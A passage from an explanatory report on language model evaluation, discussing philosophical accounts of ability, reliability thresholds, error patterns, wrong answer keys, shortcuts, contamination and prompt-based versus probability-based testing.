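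They set three requirements for any account of what a model can do and illustrate them with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky. To have the ability, he has to succeed reliably on a range of vases. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM might give any answer that a language model gives, but it is able to do hardly anything.

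Competence can stay the same while performance varies. Kevin doesn't lose his ability when the light is bad or he is distracted. Likewise, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, even though the model hasn't changed.

*Non-coincidence.* Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before and memorized the labels. Or he might be sorting them by wear, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. In either case, his score wouldn't show that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another by relying largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

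According to Harding and Sharadin, most people in machine learning assume that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some background conditions. This is a version of the possibility account. It meets the first two requirements but not the third, since a model that has memorized the answers also succeeds reliably. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. They define a model as able to do X if and only if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

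They describe such an output as the model "trying" to do X, but they don't claim that models have intentions. The word refers only to what best explains and predicts the output. A model can "try" to do X in this sense and fail.

To find out whether an output is directed at X, they propose a behavioural test with two parts:

- The output should change when the researcher changes something that matters to X.
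- The output should stay the same when the researcher changes something that doesn't matter to X.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt also says to answer 57 to every question, the model's answer is right but fails this test, because it will still be 57 when the numbers change. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may happen to answer 57, but this answer also fails, because a rewording with the same meaning may produce a different number.

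An evaluator then collects outputs under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and counts successes among the rest. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions.

### Applying the test to the dog and the cat

The four arrangements that Schuster and Linzen wrote for each item provide both kinds of change. Swapping the nouns in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat" changes which animal John owns, so the model's choice should change. Reordering the clauses to "John doesn't own a cat but he owns a dog" leaves him with the same dog, so the choice should stay the same.

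A model fails the test if it always prefers "dog", because its choice doesn't change when the nouns are swapped, or if it always prefers the most recent noun, because its choice changes with the order of the clauses. Neither model's correct answers are evidence of the ability.

The result is stranger for a model that is nearly right. Suppose that it chooses the cat after "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat" and gets the other three arrangements right. Its answer should stay the same when the clauses are reordered and change when the nouns are swapped. The wrong answer does the opposite, so it fails both parts of the test. It therefore doesn't count as even a failed attempt to track the dog, and the evaluation excludes it.

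With these two changes, an output passes only if the model is either right on all three arrangements (the output's own and the two it is compared with) or wrong on all three.

| Arrangements the model gets right | Outputs that pass the test | Passing outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | none to count |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |

An isolated mistake therefore never counts against the model. GPT-3 got all four arrangements right on about half of the items, and all of those outputs would pass. On the rest, at most one output in four would pass unless GPT-3 had got every arrangement wrong. Its success rate on the outputs that pass could therefore be far higher than its actual score. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by saying that the result is less trustworthy when few outputs pass, and that we should be wary of crediting a model with an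 ability if it "tries" on only a narrow range of items. An evaluator who uses their method should report both how many outputs passed and how many of those were right.

The bottom row of the table shows another gap. A model that always chose the animal John *doesn't* own would pass the test every time and always be wrong. It would be odd to say that this model is trying to find the available noun, when a better explanation is that it is picking out the negated one. The definition allows for this because it depends on the best explanation, but these two changes can't detect it. We can detect it with a third change, by switching to the continuations for which Schuster and Linzen made the negated noun the right answer. The model's choice should then change too, but a model that always picks the negated noun will keep picking it.

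GPT-3 doesn't fit easily into this scheme. Zhu and Frank's analysis suggests that it responded to negation but was also biased towards the nearer noun. This mixed explanation predicts its answers better than either "it tracks entities" or "it picks the last noun". Harding and Sharadin's test is designed to decide between aims, and they don't say what follows when the best explanation is a mixture. A model that is usually right and sometimes wrong may well be a mixture, so their account is least clear about the kind of model this report concerns.

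### Masked abilities in language models

Harding and Sharadin's account works better for abilities that a developer has tried to suppress. Suppose a model can write hate speech but a perfect filter blocks every such output. Harding and Sharadin say the model keeps its generic ability and lacks only the ability to use it in that product. The filter masks the ability, as the packaging masks the fragility of the glass.

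Training can have a similar effect. Developers often adjust a model using human ratings of its answers, so that it refuses harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most abilities this changes how often the model "tries", not how well it does when it "tries". Their evidence is that unusual prompts can get around the refusals and a little further training can undo them. They apply the same distinction to prompts. Worked examples help get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting.

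But suppose the training worked so perfectly that no prompt could ever get the model to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the ability was gone. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it "tried". They acknowledge that this is Lehrer's problem with the red candy again, and suggest borrowing a fix from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), who require that the agent have a "practically available" action by which it would succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves "practically available" unexplained. Harding and Sharadin do explain it for language models. They say an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. Availability is then a matter of degree, so a model that produces hate speech once in a billion attempts still has the ability available to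 it, but only barely.

### Ability and knowledge

Chomsky's competence is different from all of these because it is a body of knowledge and has no success rate. A speaker might know the rules of English and be entirely unable to use them, just as a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope may still know how to ski and be able to teach it.

So if competence is understood in Chomsky's sense, a score of 85% is something to explain, not a measure of how much of the competence someone has. The speaker may lack one of the rules, as Zhu and Frank concluded about the rule that a repeated "a dog" introduces another dog. Or the speaker may know all the rules, but something interferes with their use. On a view like Jaster's, by contrast, the ability consists in the success rate across the relevant situations, so a lower rate is less of the ability.

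In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf take a position between the two. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge" because critics might say that it applies only to humans. Unlike Chomsky's definition, theirs refers to success, but only under ideal conditions, so a poor score under ordinary conditions doesn't settle whether the system has the competence. It is hard to say which conditions are ideal, because they must remove obstacles to using the competence without supplying any part of it.

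Their view also differs from Harding and Sharadin's about shortcuts. Millière and Rathkopf think a system that looks up sums in a table isn't competent at addition, because it can't handle a sum that isn't in the table. But Harding and Sharadin think it would be fair to say that Kevin can detect forgeries if he had memorized every Ming vase in existence, or had a rule of thumb that was right about all of them. On their view, if he works for an auctioneer who sells only vases he has memorized, he has the ability in that job, though not in general.

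A model that follows the rule "choose the noun in the clause without a negative word" would be right on every dog-and-cat item with "doesn't own". Harding and Sharadin could say that it has the ability in settings where all the texts are of that kind. It lacks the general ability, because the rule doesn't determine which noun to choose in "John owns a dog and wants to own a cat", where neither clause is negative.

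Harding and Sharadin admit that their behavioural test can't separate two abilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Some philosophers would say that real understanding and a perfect sensitivity to word patterns are two such abilities. In these cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at what happens inside the model.

### How much help can a prompt give?

Their definition requires only that a model succeed under *some* background conditions. This is meant to be fair to models that need an unusual prompt, but it might credit models with abilities they lack. They discuss prompts that contain the answer, which the behavioural test excludes, but a prompt that supplies the rule is harder to exclude.

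Suppose a model does badly on the dog-and-cat test until we add this rule to the prompt: "If a sentence says that someone doesn't own a thing, the next sentence can't refer to that thing." The model then gets every arrangement right. Its choice changes when the nouns swap places but not when the clauses do, so it seems to have the ability under these conditions. But the prompt supplied the rule, and we wanted to know whether the model had already learned it.

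One way to separate the two is to change the rule. Harding and Sharadin suggest a similar test for the prompt that says to answer 57, which is to replace 57 with another number and see whether the output follows. A researcher could give the model a false rule that the next sentence may refer only to the thing the person doesn't own. If the model's choices reverse, it is following the prompt. This isn't conclusive, because someone who knows English well could also follow a false rule. A better check is to use contexts that the original rule doesn't cover, such as "John failed to find an answer" or "John wants to catch a fish". If the original prompt also improves the model's choices there, it has probably reminded the model of something it had already learned. If it doesn't, the model has probably learned to apply a stated rule, which is useful but isn't the ability to follow what a text has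 introduced.

A prompt can even solve the test item for the model. In Harding and Sharadin's framework, a prompting strategy is any procedure for turning a test item into an input, so the procedure could delete the negated clause and give the model only "John owns a dog". The model would then prefer the dog every time, and its choices would change exactly when they should.

Harding and Sharadin have a partial answer. They say that when the machinery around a model becomes complex enough, we should treat the combination as a new model. The deleting procedure and the language model together have the ability, though the language model alone may not. But they also say that the boundary is largely a matter of convention, so the definition doesn't tell us when a prompt has become part of the system.

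It may be better to ask how much help the model needs. Harding and Sharadin suggest asking this about further training. If a model succeeds after very little of it, that is indirect evidence that the ability was already there, and the amount required could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. The same could apply to prompts. A model that succeeds after "Continue the text sensibly" needs less help than one that needs three worked examples, and much less than one that needs the rule spelled out.

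### How reliable is reliable enough?

None of these accounts includes a success rate that a model has to reach, and ordinary usage doesn't settle it. We say that Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds although he almost never does. An artist who produces only one or two great works in a lifetime may still have been able to produce great art. Kenny thought that one performance might be enough to show that someone can push their wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope over Niagara Falls. But we wouldn't say that someone can drive if they crash on every tenth trip.

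How strongly one success supports the claim that someone has an ability depends partly on how easily it could happen by luck. Nobody crosses Niagara on a tightrope by accident, so a single crossing is strong evidence. One correct answer on a two-option test is very weak evidence, because a guesser will be right half the time.

The rest of the difference comes from what we want to know the answer for. Harding and Sharadin note that with some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, we may be concerned if there is any situation at all in which the model succeeds. Arithmetic shows why the threshold should be so low. Suppose that a model gives usable instructions for a crime on 1% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting them at least once:

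1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Now suppose that another model works out what a phrase refers to correctly 99% of the time, and that a lawyer uses it to read a contract with 50 such phrases. The chance that it gets all of them right is only about 61%:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

It can be reasonable to say that the first model is able to do the harmful thing when it succeeds 1% of the time, and that the second can't yet be relied on when it succeeds 99% of the time, because the criminal needs only one success and the lawyer needs to avoid even one failure. In practice, though, repeated attempts at the same request are seldom independent, and the criminal also has to recognize which answer is usable.

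Whether the word "able" applies to a model depends on the interests of the people talking about it, but how often the model succeeds on a given kind of item under given conditions does not. This distinction addresses a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about the possibility account, that it is odd to think that what someone is able to do could depend on the interests of the people talking about them. Two people who agree on the model's success rate may still disagree about whether it "can" follow a text. They then disagree about how much reliability to demand, and further testing of the model will not settle that.

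## What can an accuracy score below 100% show about ability?

Even if everyone agrees on how often a model succeeds, that number doesn't explain the failures. Suppose that a model scores 84% on a long version of the dog-and-cat test, where every question has two options. At least four things could explain the score:

- The model knows the rule for some items and guesses on the rest.
- It applies the rule to every item but makes random slips.
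- It follows a shortcut that usually gives the same answer as the rule.
- It is always right, but the answer key is sometimes wrong.

### Guesses, slips and the stricter score

If the model knows the answer to a share c of the items and guesses on the others, it gets half of its guesses right:

c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.84, so c = 0.68

This model can reliably answer only 68% of the items. A model that has the rule for every item but errs at random on 16% of its answers gets the same score, 84%.

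Systematicity, the stricter measure that requires the right answer in all four arrangements, separates the two. The guessing model gets all four right on every item it knows, and by luck on one in sixteen of the others:

0.68 + 0.32 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.70

The slipping model has to avoid a slip four times in a row:

0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50

With 84% accuracy, the strict score can be as low as 36% or as high as 84%, depending on the pattern of errors.

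| How the model gets 84% | Items right in all four arrangements |
|---|---|
| It misses exactly one arrangement on 64% of items | 36% |
| It slips independently on 16% of its answers | 50% |
| It knows 68% of items and guesses on the rest | 70% |
| It misses all four arrangements on 16% of items | 84% |

The lowest score might come from a model that tends to pick the nearest noun and so gets one arrangement of many items wrong. The highest could come from a model that consistently misinterprets one construction, such as by treating "John wants to own a cat" as introducing a cat. But a perfect model would also get 84% on both measures if the answer key were wrong for 16% of the items in all four arrangements.

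A researcher needs enough items to tell guesses from slips. With only 16 items in four arrangements each, the slipping model would get all four arrangements right on about 8 items, and the guessing model on about 11. The slipping model would reach 11 or more by chance about one time in ten. With 128 items, the expected numbers are 64 and 90, and the slipping model is very unlikely to reach 90 by chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

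More rearrangements also help distinguish the two models. With ten versions of every item, the slipping model would get all ten right only 17% of the time, while the guessing model would stay at 68%. Strict scores from tests with different numbers of versions therefore aren't comparable.

Even with plenty of items, the strict score doesn't identify the cause of the errors, because slips may be more common on hard items. A model that never slips on half of the items and slips 32% of the time on the other half has an accuracy of 84% and a strict score of 61%, which is between the strict scores of the guessing model and the slipping model. There is also no sharp boundary between guessing and slipping, since guessing between two options is the same as slipping half the time.

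The strict score doesn't separate partial knowledge from a shortcut either. A model might follow the rule "choose the noun in the clause without a negative word". If the rule works on 68% of the items and the model guesses on the rest, it also gets 84% and 70%. To detect the shortcut, we have to look at *which* items the model fails.

The same is true of a strict score near 50%, like GPT-3's in 2022. Random slips would be equally common in all four arrangements, but a bias towards the nearest noun, which Zhu and Frank found, would put most of the errors in the two arrangements where the affirmative clause comes first.

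### Asking the same question again

A continuation comparison gives the same result every time, but a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Researchers can use this variation to study its errors. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, defines two common measures. *Pass@k* is the share of cases that a model gets right in at least one of k attempts, and *pass^k* is the share it gets right in all k. Neither shows whether a model that fails gives the same wrong answer every time, so the benchmark also measures how often all k attempts agree, whether right or wrong.

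*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests eight models on 100 questions. Tang wrote the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not measure how well people do. One asks whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered correctly 80.3% of the time and got 74% of the questions right in every run.

The gap between these two figures is much smaller than random slips would have produced, though Tang treats it as a sign that the models reason unreliably. Tang reports ten runs per question, but also 300 responses per model, which would be three runs per question. If its slips were independent, the model would have been right every time on 52% of the questions with three runs, or on 11% with ten. On the 26 questions that it didn't always get right, it was right only about a quarter of the time, so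 most of its errors came from particular questions that it tended to get wrong. There were also three questions that none of the eight models ever got right.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents, which are models that use tools and work in several steps, five times on each task. The tasks involved web research and customer service. The 15 underlying models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is:

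(2p − 1)²

This measure equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers average it over all tasks. If our two models with 84% accuracy slipped or guessed anew on each run, the slipping model would score 0.46 over many runs and the guessing model would score 0.68.

Consistency was low for all 15 models. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This doesn't necessarily make the smaller models better, because a model that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score.

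*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different task, diagnosing the causes of faults. It compares two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol, over three runs. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol than for Luna. But the share solved in some runs and not in others was 32% to 36% for Luna and 7% or 8% for Sol. Most of Sol's advantage therefore came from reliably solving cases that Luna solved only sometimes. A single run could easily have misled the researchers, since one method using Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs.

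This variation is common in commercial systems. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that 12 of 14 commercial deployments changed at least one label when given the same prompt again. Part of the cause lies outside the model. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice wherever they could, but server load and rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still change the results.

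Repeating a question can't reveal every kind of guess. A model that always answers "dog" will do so on every repetition, whatever John owns. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which ran every test five times, makes the general point that a model can be stable and still systematically wrong. The researcher has to change the question to expose a fixed bias.

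Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, did this by rewording questions about facts and mathematics without changing their meaning. They tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with random word choice turned off. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. Yet for some combinations of model and benchmark, answers to as many as 23% of the questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the researchers took GPT-3.5's most common answer across the wordings of each question. That answer differed from its answer to the original wording on 12.7% of the questions, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so accuracy rose by only 1.5 points.

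A few of these changes may have occurred because the rewording altered the question's meaning. Human annotators checked a sample of the pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Mismatched pairs are therefore too rare to explain changes on 23% of questions.

### What the wrong answers look like

The wrong answers can also show how a model works. Multiplication is a good test case because a researcher can try every problem up to a given size. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models all 9,801 multiplication problems that pair two whole numbers from 1 to 99. The models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters both got 98.6% right.

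Sato's measure, the *zero-error horizon*, is the largest number n for which a model correctly multiplies every pair of numbers up to n. It was 33 for the smaller of these two models and 42 for the larger. The idea is that a model with memorized answers will have gaps anywhere, including among easy problems, while one that follows a procedure should fail mainly on hard problems, such as those with a lot of carrying.

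Individual errors seem to fit this idea. A much smaller Qwen model answered 42 to 1 × 21, an answer nobody who understood multiplication would give. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,006 to 34 × 29. The correct answer is 986, so the model got the last digit right and could have made a carrying error.

But the horizon is fragile because it depends on a single error. When Sato changed the wording of the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model's horizon rose from 33 to 46 and the larger model's fell from 42 to 40, which reversed their order. Statistics on all the answers are more convincing. The correlation between being right on a problem and how often the problem appeared in a large collection of web text fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. The share of errors that missed by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% to 90%. Both trends suggest that the larger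 models relied less on memorized answers and more on a procedure that sometimes went wrong.

Stronger models also make errors on tiny problems. In January 2026, Sato found that GPT-5.2 got every product of numbers up to 126 right but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. It also said that the string 11000 has an odd number of ones. Sato had told the model to give only the answer. But GPT-5.2 often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced even when it could reason first.

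Some failures are too regular to be slips. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Each of the 17 tasks had five items, and GPT-5.5 missed all five on 11 of the tasks. A model that slipped on 16% of its answers would miss all five items on a task about once in 10,000 tries. GPT-5.5 must have lacked something these tasks require, but a score of zero doesn't show whether it lacked the ability to count loops or something else the test demands.

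### When the answer key is wrong

Once models reach about 95% on a test, researchers often call it saturated and blame the remaining errors on bad questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether this was true of 15 benchmarks. They tested several strong models on the questions and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions.

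In one GSM8K problem, a farmer has ten stalls but divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". In SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, one question is how many bags of cookies there are. The problem text gives the number as 14, but the answer key gives 2.

Bad questions and wrong answer keys caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP and 48% on GSM8K, but only 10% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In one Winograd item, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models tested, the leading ones of January 2025, wrongly said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. So the assumption about saturated tests was right for some benchmarks and badly wrong for others.

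We can correct for wrong keys if we know how common they are. Suppose that a share e of the keys on a two-option test is wrong, that the wrong keys fall on items at random and that the model is really right on a share a. It gets credit when it is right and the key is too, or when both are wrong:

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the keys are wrong, a score of 84% means that the model was really right on 92.5% of the items.

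Wrong answer keys can also distort other measurements. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. On the clean tasks, the agents were more accurate and their stated confidence matched their results better.

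A model can also do suspiciously well on a flawed test. Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of bad questions in GSM8K was larger than the share of questions that leading models reportedly got wrong, so the models must have matched the answer key on some of the bad questions. They may have read an ambiguous question the same way its author did, or seen the answer during training.

### High scores without the ability

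The classic demonstration that a shortcut can earn a high score concerns inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. A model using this shortcut would correctly answer that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would wrongly answer that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

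The models' training set, MNLI, had 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut and 261 that contradicted it, so the shortcut gave the right answer on 89% of the examples where it applied. Training therefore did little to favor a better method.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set called HANS, in which this shortcut and two narrower versions of it are right on half of the 30,000 examples and wrong on the other half. They tested four models, including BERT, that had scored well on MNLI's own test. The models were almost always right when the shortcuts were right, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the shortcuts were wrong, although guessing would have given 50%. For pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT always answered that the first sentence implies the second.

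This shows that the high scores did not come from the rules of inference, but BERT may still have had information about who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT did well on other grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, and they reduced the failures by adding examples like those in HANS to the training set. They think training on MNLI had done too little to make the models use such information.

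The Winograd Schema Challenge had a similar weakness. In one pair of sentences, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" removed in one sentence and repaired in the other. Working out what "it" refers to is supposed to require common sense, but people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes a study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues that turned such items into nonsense that people couldn't be expected to answer. RoBERTa, a model that sometimes scored above 80% on the real test, still got at least 60% of the nonsense items right. Guessing would give 50%, so the wording must have given away some of the answers.

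*Contamination* happens when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and found 13.8% of them online with the answer. Finding a question online doesn't prove that a model has memorized it, so they also reworded 100 other questions to describe each one's main subject indirectly instead of naming it. The average accuracy of six models fell by 7 points.

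The drop is consistent with memorization, but an indirect description also makes a question harder to understand. The effect varied greatly between models: two lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o lost nothing. The researchers also hid one of the wrong options and asked the models to reproduce it, which they did word for word in 14% of cases on average. This is better evidence, because a model has little chance of producing the exact wording of a wrong option it hasn't seen before. The researchers' headline claim, that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorization, is much weaker because it also counts options that a model reproduced only in part and single missing words that it may have guessed from the rest of the question.

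In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) looked for memorization by making famous puzzles trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. But if there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

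The researchers made 97 such pairs. Models that did well on the original puzzles often failed the trivial versions, and reused steps from the original solutions. The researchers then changed the story in 64 of the trivial versions but kept the logic, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on these than on the trivial versions that resembled the originals. So the models could often do the easy reasoning, but their memory of the original puzzles interfered. That memory also made their scores on the original puzzles a poor measure of their reasoning.

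### From a benchmark to the ability it is named after

Shortcuts and contamination both threaten a test's construct validity. Social scientists call an ability such as mathematical reasoning a *construct*, a theoretical quantity that we can't measure directly as we can height. A benchmark has to measure the construct indirectly, through a task and a way of scoring it.

Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve primary-school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the key. But a model also needs to understand the text and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer may not be a failure of reasoning. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of primary-school mathematics, but are more doubtful about claims that it measures logical reasoning in general. They also think contamination has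 probably raised scores over time, since models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind.

In a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, about 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. About 39% took at least some of their questions from readily available sources, which can distort what a score means. For example, an exam that students sit without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

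*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks that compare a test with other tests. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability give similar results. *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different abilities can give different results. If the dog-and-cat test measures whether models keep track of discourse entities, models that do well on it should also do well on LIEDER. Results on the two tests should also match each other more closely than either set matches results on a vocabulary test.

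### The dispute over what scores show

Some researchers read capability from total scores. The best argument for this is statistical. Any one question has quirks, but they tend to cancel out over thousands of questions and many benchmarks. A *latent factor model* makes this precise. In its simplest form, a model's score x on benchmark j depends on its underlying capability θ, on how strongly the benchmark reflects this capability (λ) and on an error specific to the benchmark (ε):

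xⱼ = λⱼθ + εⱼ

If one underlying capability accounts for most of the agreement between many mathematics benchmarks, this is some evidence that they measure the same thing.

Very different models can have the same average score. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that one system might fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. A single model's scores can also vary widely by topic. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite a result of 54% on a mathematics benchmark, with scores from 27% to 74% on individual topics. A latent factor doesn't solve this problem. It describes how scores rise and fall together across models, which might happen simply because models with more training do better at everything. It can't show whether a particular model knows a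 rule, guesses or slips.

Other researchers require consistency. Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable on a kind of task only if it gets all, or nearly all, clear questions right. Faghih and colleagues report both "reliable capability", the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, and "maximum capability", the share it gets right in at least one. They take a large gap between the two scores to mean that the model has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it.

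That is reasonable when lucky guesses are rare, as they are for most of the open-ended questions in their study. It would be a mistake on a test with two options. With four versions of every item, a model that only guessed would be right at least once on 94% of them:

1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.94

The strict score has the opposite fault, because it treats one slip like complete ignorance. Requiring every answer to be right makes sense if we want to rely on the model, as the lawyer with 50 phrases to interpret does. But it is too harsh a test of whether the model knows the rule, and we rarely apply it to people, whose scores are usually averaged over many participants.

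A third group doubts that any benchmark can define an ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, warns that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. Elazar goes further and says that a good score shows only that a model does well on that dataset. Dhar and colleagues would measure how well a model does across a wide range of tasks and how its success declines as the tasks get harder. They reject basing evaluation on a fixed set of tasks or on a hidden trait called intelligence.

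Mitchell's warning is sound, but Elazar's conclusion is too strong. By the same reasoning, the failures on HANS would show only that models do badly on HANS. They showed more because McCoy and colleagues had worked out in advance which answers would follow from the shortcut and which from the rules of inference. A score can support a claim about an ability in the same way if the test includes items on which the rival explanations predict different answers. Dhar and colleagues' argument is mainly about general intelligence and leaves room for narrower abilities, such as keeping track of which animals a text has introduced. Their alternative also requires someone to decide which tasks to include and how hard each one is.

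Part of the disagreement is about what the score is for. A score of 84% is a good estimate of how often a model will be right on more items of the same kind, whether it guesses, slips or uses a shortcut. How the model got that score matters when the items change. On sentences like "John owns a dog and wants to own a cat", a model that slips would still be right 84% of the time, while a model that looks for negative words would have to guess and be right only half the time.

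## Can the way a model is tested hide what it knows?

BERT scored well on MNLI without following the rules of inference. Conversely, a model can have an ability and still fail a test of it because the test also requires something else. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a false-belief test, in which a child has to say what a person with mistaken information will think or do. She may fail because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. A *base model*, which has been trained only to continue text, may fail the same test because it doesn't reply in the right format, even if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the other options.

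### Asking for a judgment or comparing probabilities

Suppose we want to know whether a model can tell "Every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "Every child have studied". We can number the sentences and ask the model which is better English, or we can check which one it gives the higher probability. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call the model's answer a *metalinguistic judgment*, because it is a statement about language. To give one, the model has to be sensitive to the error, but it also has to understand the question, keep track of which sentence has which number and report the result.

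Hu and Levy compared the two methods on three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They used four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview"
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
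- choosing the better of two sentences

Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The prompts for judging grammar worked better when they showed both sentences than when they showed one at a time.

The word-prediction task gives the clearest evidence that the question itself causes trouble. After "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", a model gives some probability to "wings". A researcher can put a question before the same words: "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" The model already computes this, so if it handled the question perfectly, it would give "wings" the same probability with or without the question. In most cases, the right word was less probable with the question. Across the tasks, the two measures also tended to agree less as the prompts moved further from continuing a text.

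Hu and Levy concluded that failing such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule of grammar. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) adds that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgments about it.

Prompting can also raise a model's score. When Hu and Levy tested a GPT-3.5 model on pairs of Chinese sentences, it got about 60% right when scored by the probabilities it assigned to the sentences and 80% when prompted. They suggest that a model optimized for English may benefit from the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

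Another problem with prompts is that models may favour an answer because of its position. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out that the accuracy of such a model reflects the strength of this preference and not what it knows. The remedy is to present each pair in both orders, but the scoring matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the answer "1" a probability of 0.9 when the better sentence comes first and 0.8 when it comes second. It answers "1" both times and scores 50%, which is chance level. Yet its probabilities shifted in the right direction. We can detect this by multiplying the probabilities of the two right answers and comparing the product with that of the two wrong ones:

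0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the right answers, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the wrong ones

By this measure, the model gets the item right.

### Why the gap is larger for small models

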